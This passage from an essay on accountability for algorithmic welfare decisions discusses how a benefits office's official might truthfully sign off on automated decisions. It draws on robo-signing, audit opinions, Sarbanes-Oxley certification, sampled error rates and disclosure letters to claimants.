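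Ben Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. The benefits office would have to publish how often its reviewers catch errors before relying on them as a safeguard.

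Green's approach puts the duty on people who can choose the system, set the staffing and pay for the tests. But approval before launch is weak evidence about a system that later changes, so the office would need to seek new approval after major updates. An institution can also divide responsibility among so many people that nobody is accountable. The approach therefore still needs a named person who can stop the system when the evidence changes.

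Some writers think certain decisions need a human judge whatever the error rates. In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that, in a democracy, those who judge others should also be liable to face judgement. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be put on trial, but a machine could not. Their argument mainly concerns criminal justice, but a similar one could apply to taking away a family's income.

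Most of the evidence on automation bias concerns people who saw a machine's answer first, so it does not defeat this position. A caseworker who decides a claim from the original file, before seeing what the system proposed, is doing more than approving a request on a screen. Deciding the office's 1,500 stops this way would take about 250 hours a month, or the working time of fewer than two people. Someone would then have considered each family's case and could explain the result. The office would still have to meet Green's demand for evidence by showing that these caseworkers decided well.

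### Signing for the system

A signature can mislead if it implies an examination that never happened. In 2010 it emerged that employees of American mortgage companies had been signing thousands of court documents a month to support repossessing people's homes. Many of the documents stated that the signer had personal knowledge of the borrower's account, when the signer had not looked at it. Many of the borrowers had missed payments, but the claims of personal knowledge were still false. In 2012 five of the largest companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement covering this "robo-signing" and other abuses.

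An official could avoid making such a false claim by signing for the system and its checks instead of for each decision. A company's auditor similarly identifies the accounts the audit covers, explains that only a sample of the evidence was examined, and gives reasonable but not absolute assurance. *READY or Not* proposes a comparable summary for AI agents, called a deployment profile, which gives a system's measured reliability, the human review it needs, and the scope and assumptions behind those figures.

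For the benefits office, using the stratified sample described earlier, the official's statement might include these points:

- The approval covers 50,000 decisions made in October by a named version of the system, with recorded instructions and settings.
- The official has not read any of the files.
- Caseworkers re-decided 600 random files without seeing the system's answers. They found 60 errors in 300 stops, four in 100 changes of amount and three in 200 renewals.
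- The office estimates that about 1,090 of the 50,000 decisions are wrong, including about 300 of the 1,500 stops.
- The sample included too few market traders to estimate their error rate.
- Nobody has changed the system since its last full test.
- A named team can reopen any decision and has the authority to reverse it.

The official would find it very hard to approve the whole batch after writing this down, because they would be signing a statement that about one in five of the families losing their benefit should have kept it.

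Besides accepting the accounts outright, an auditor in this position can accept them except for a stated problem (a qualified opinion), reject them (an adverse opinion), or decline to give an opinion if there is too little evidence to judge. The official could likewise release the renewals and changes but hold the stops for case review, and could refuse to approve anything in a month when nobody had checked a sample.

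The official is less independent than an auditor, because they work for the office whose decisions they approve. They are more like an American chief executive, who must certify under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that they have evaluated the company's controls and told its auditors about serious weaknesses. Outside auditors then examine the accounts. The benefits office would similarly need someone outside its management to choose the sample and check the official's figures.

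The statement could also turn into boilerplate that the official signs every month without reading. Requiring fresh figures and sending them to an outside body that asks questions would make this less likely. Managers could test the official here too, by occasionally including a figure that contradicts the audit results and seeing whether the official notices.

Disclosing that nobody reviewed the cases does not make bulk sign-off lawful where the law requires individual review. If a Cigna medical director had written "I have not reviewed these patients' claims" above the signature, patients would have known what had happened, but the plans would still have required a medical director's decision.

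Claimants need a shorter version in their letters. It should tell them that a computer system made the decision, that no official has read their file, and how to ask for someone to read it. The office has to plan staff time for these requests. If one in ten of the 2,500 households whose benefit changed asked for a review, caseworkers would need about 42 hours that month to read their files.
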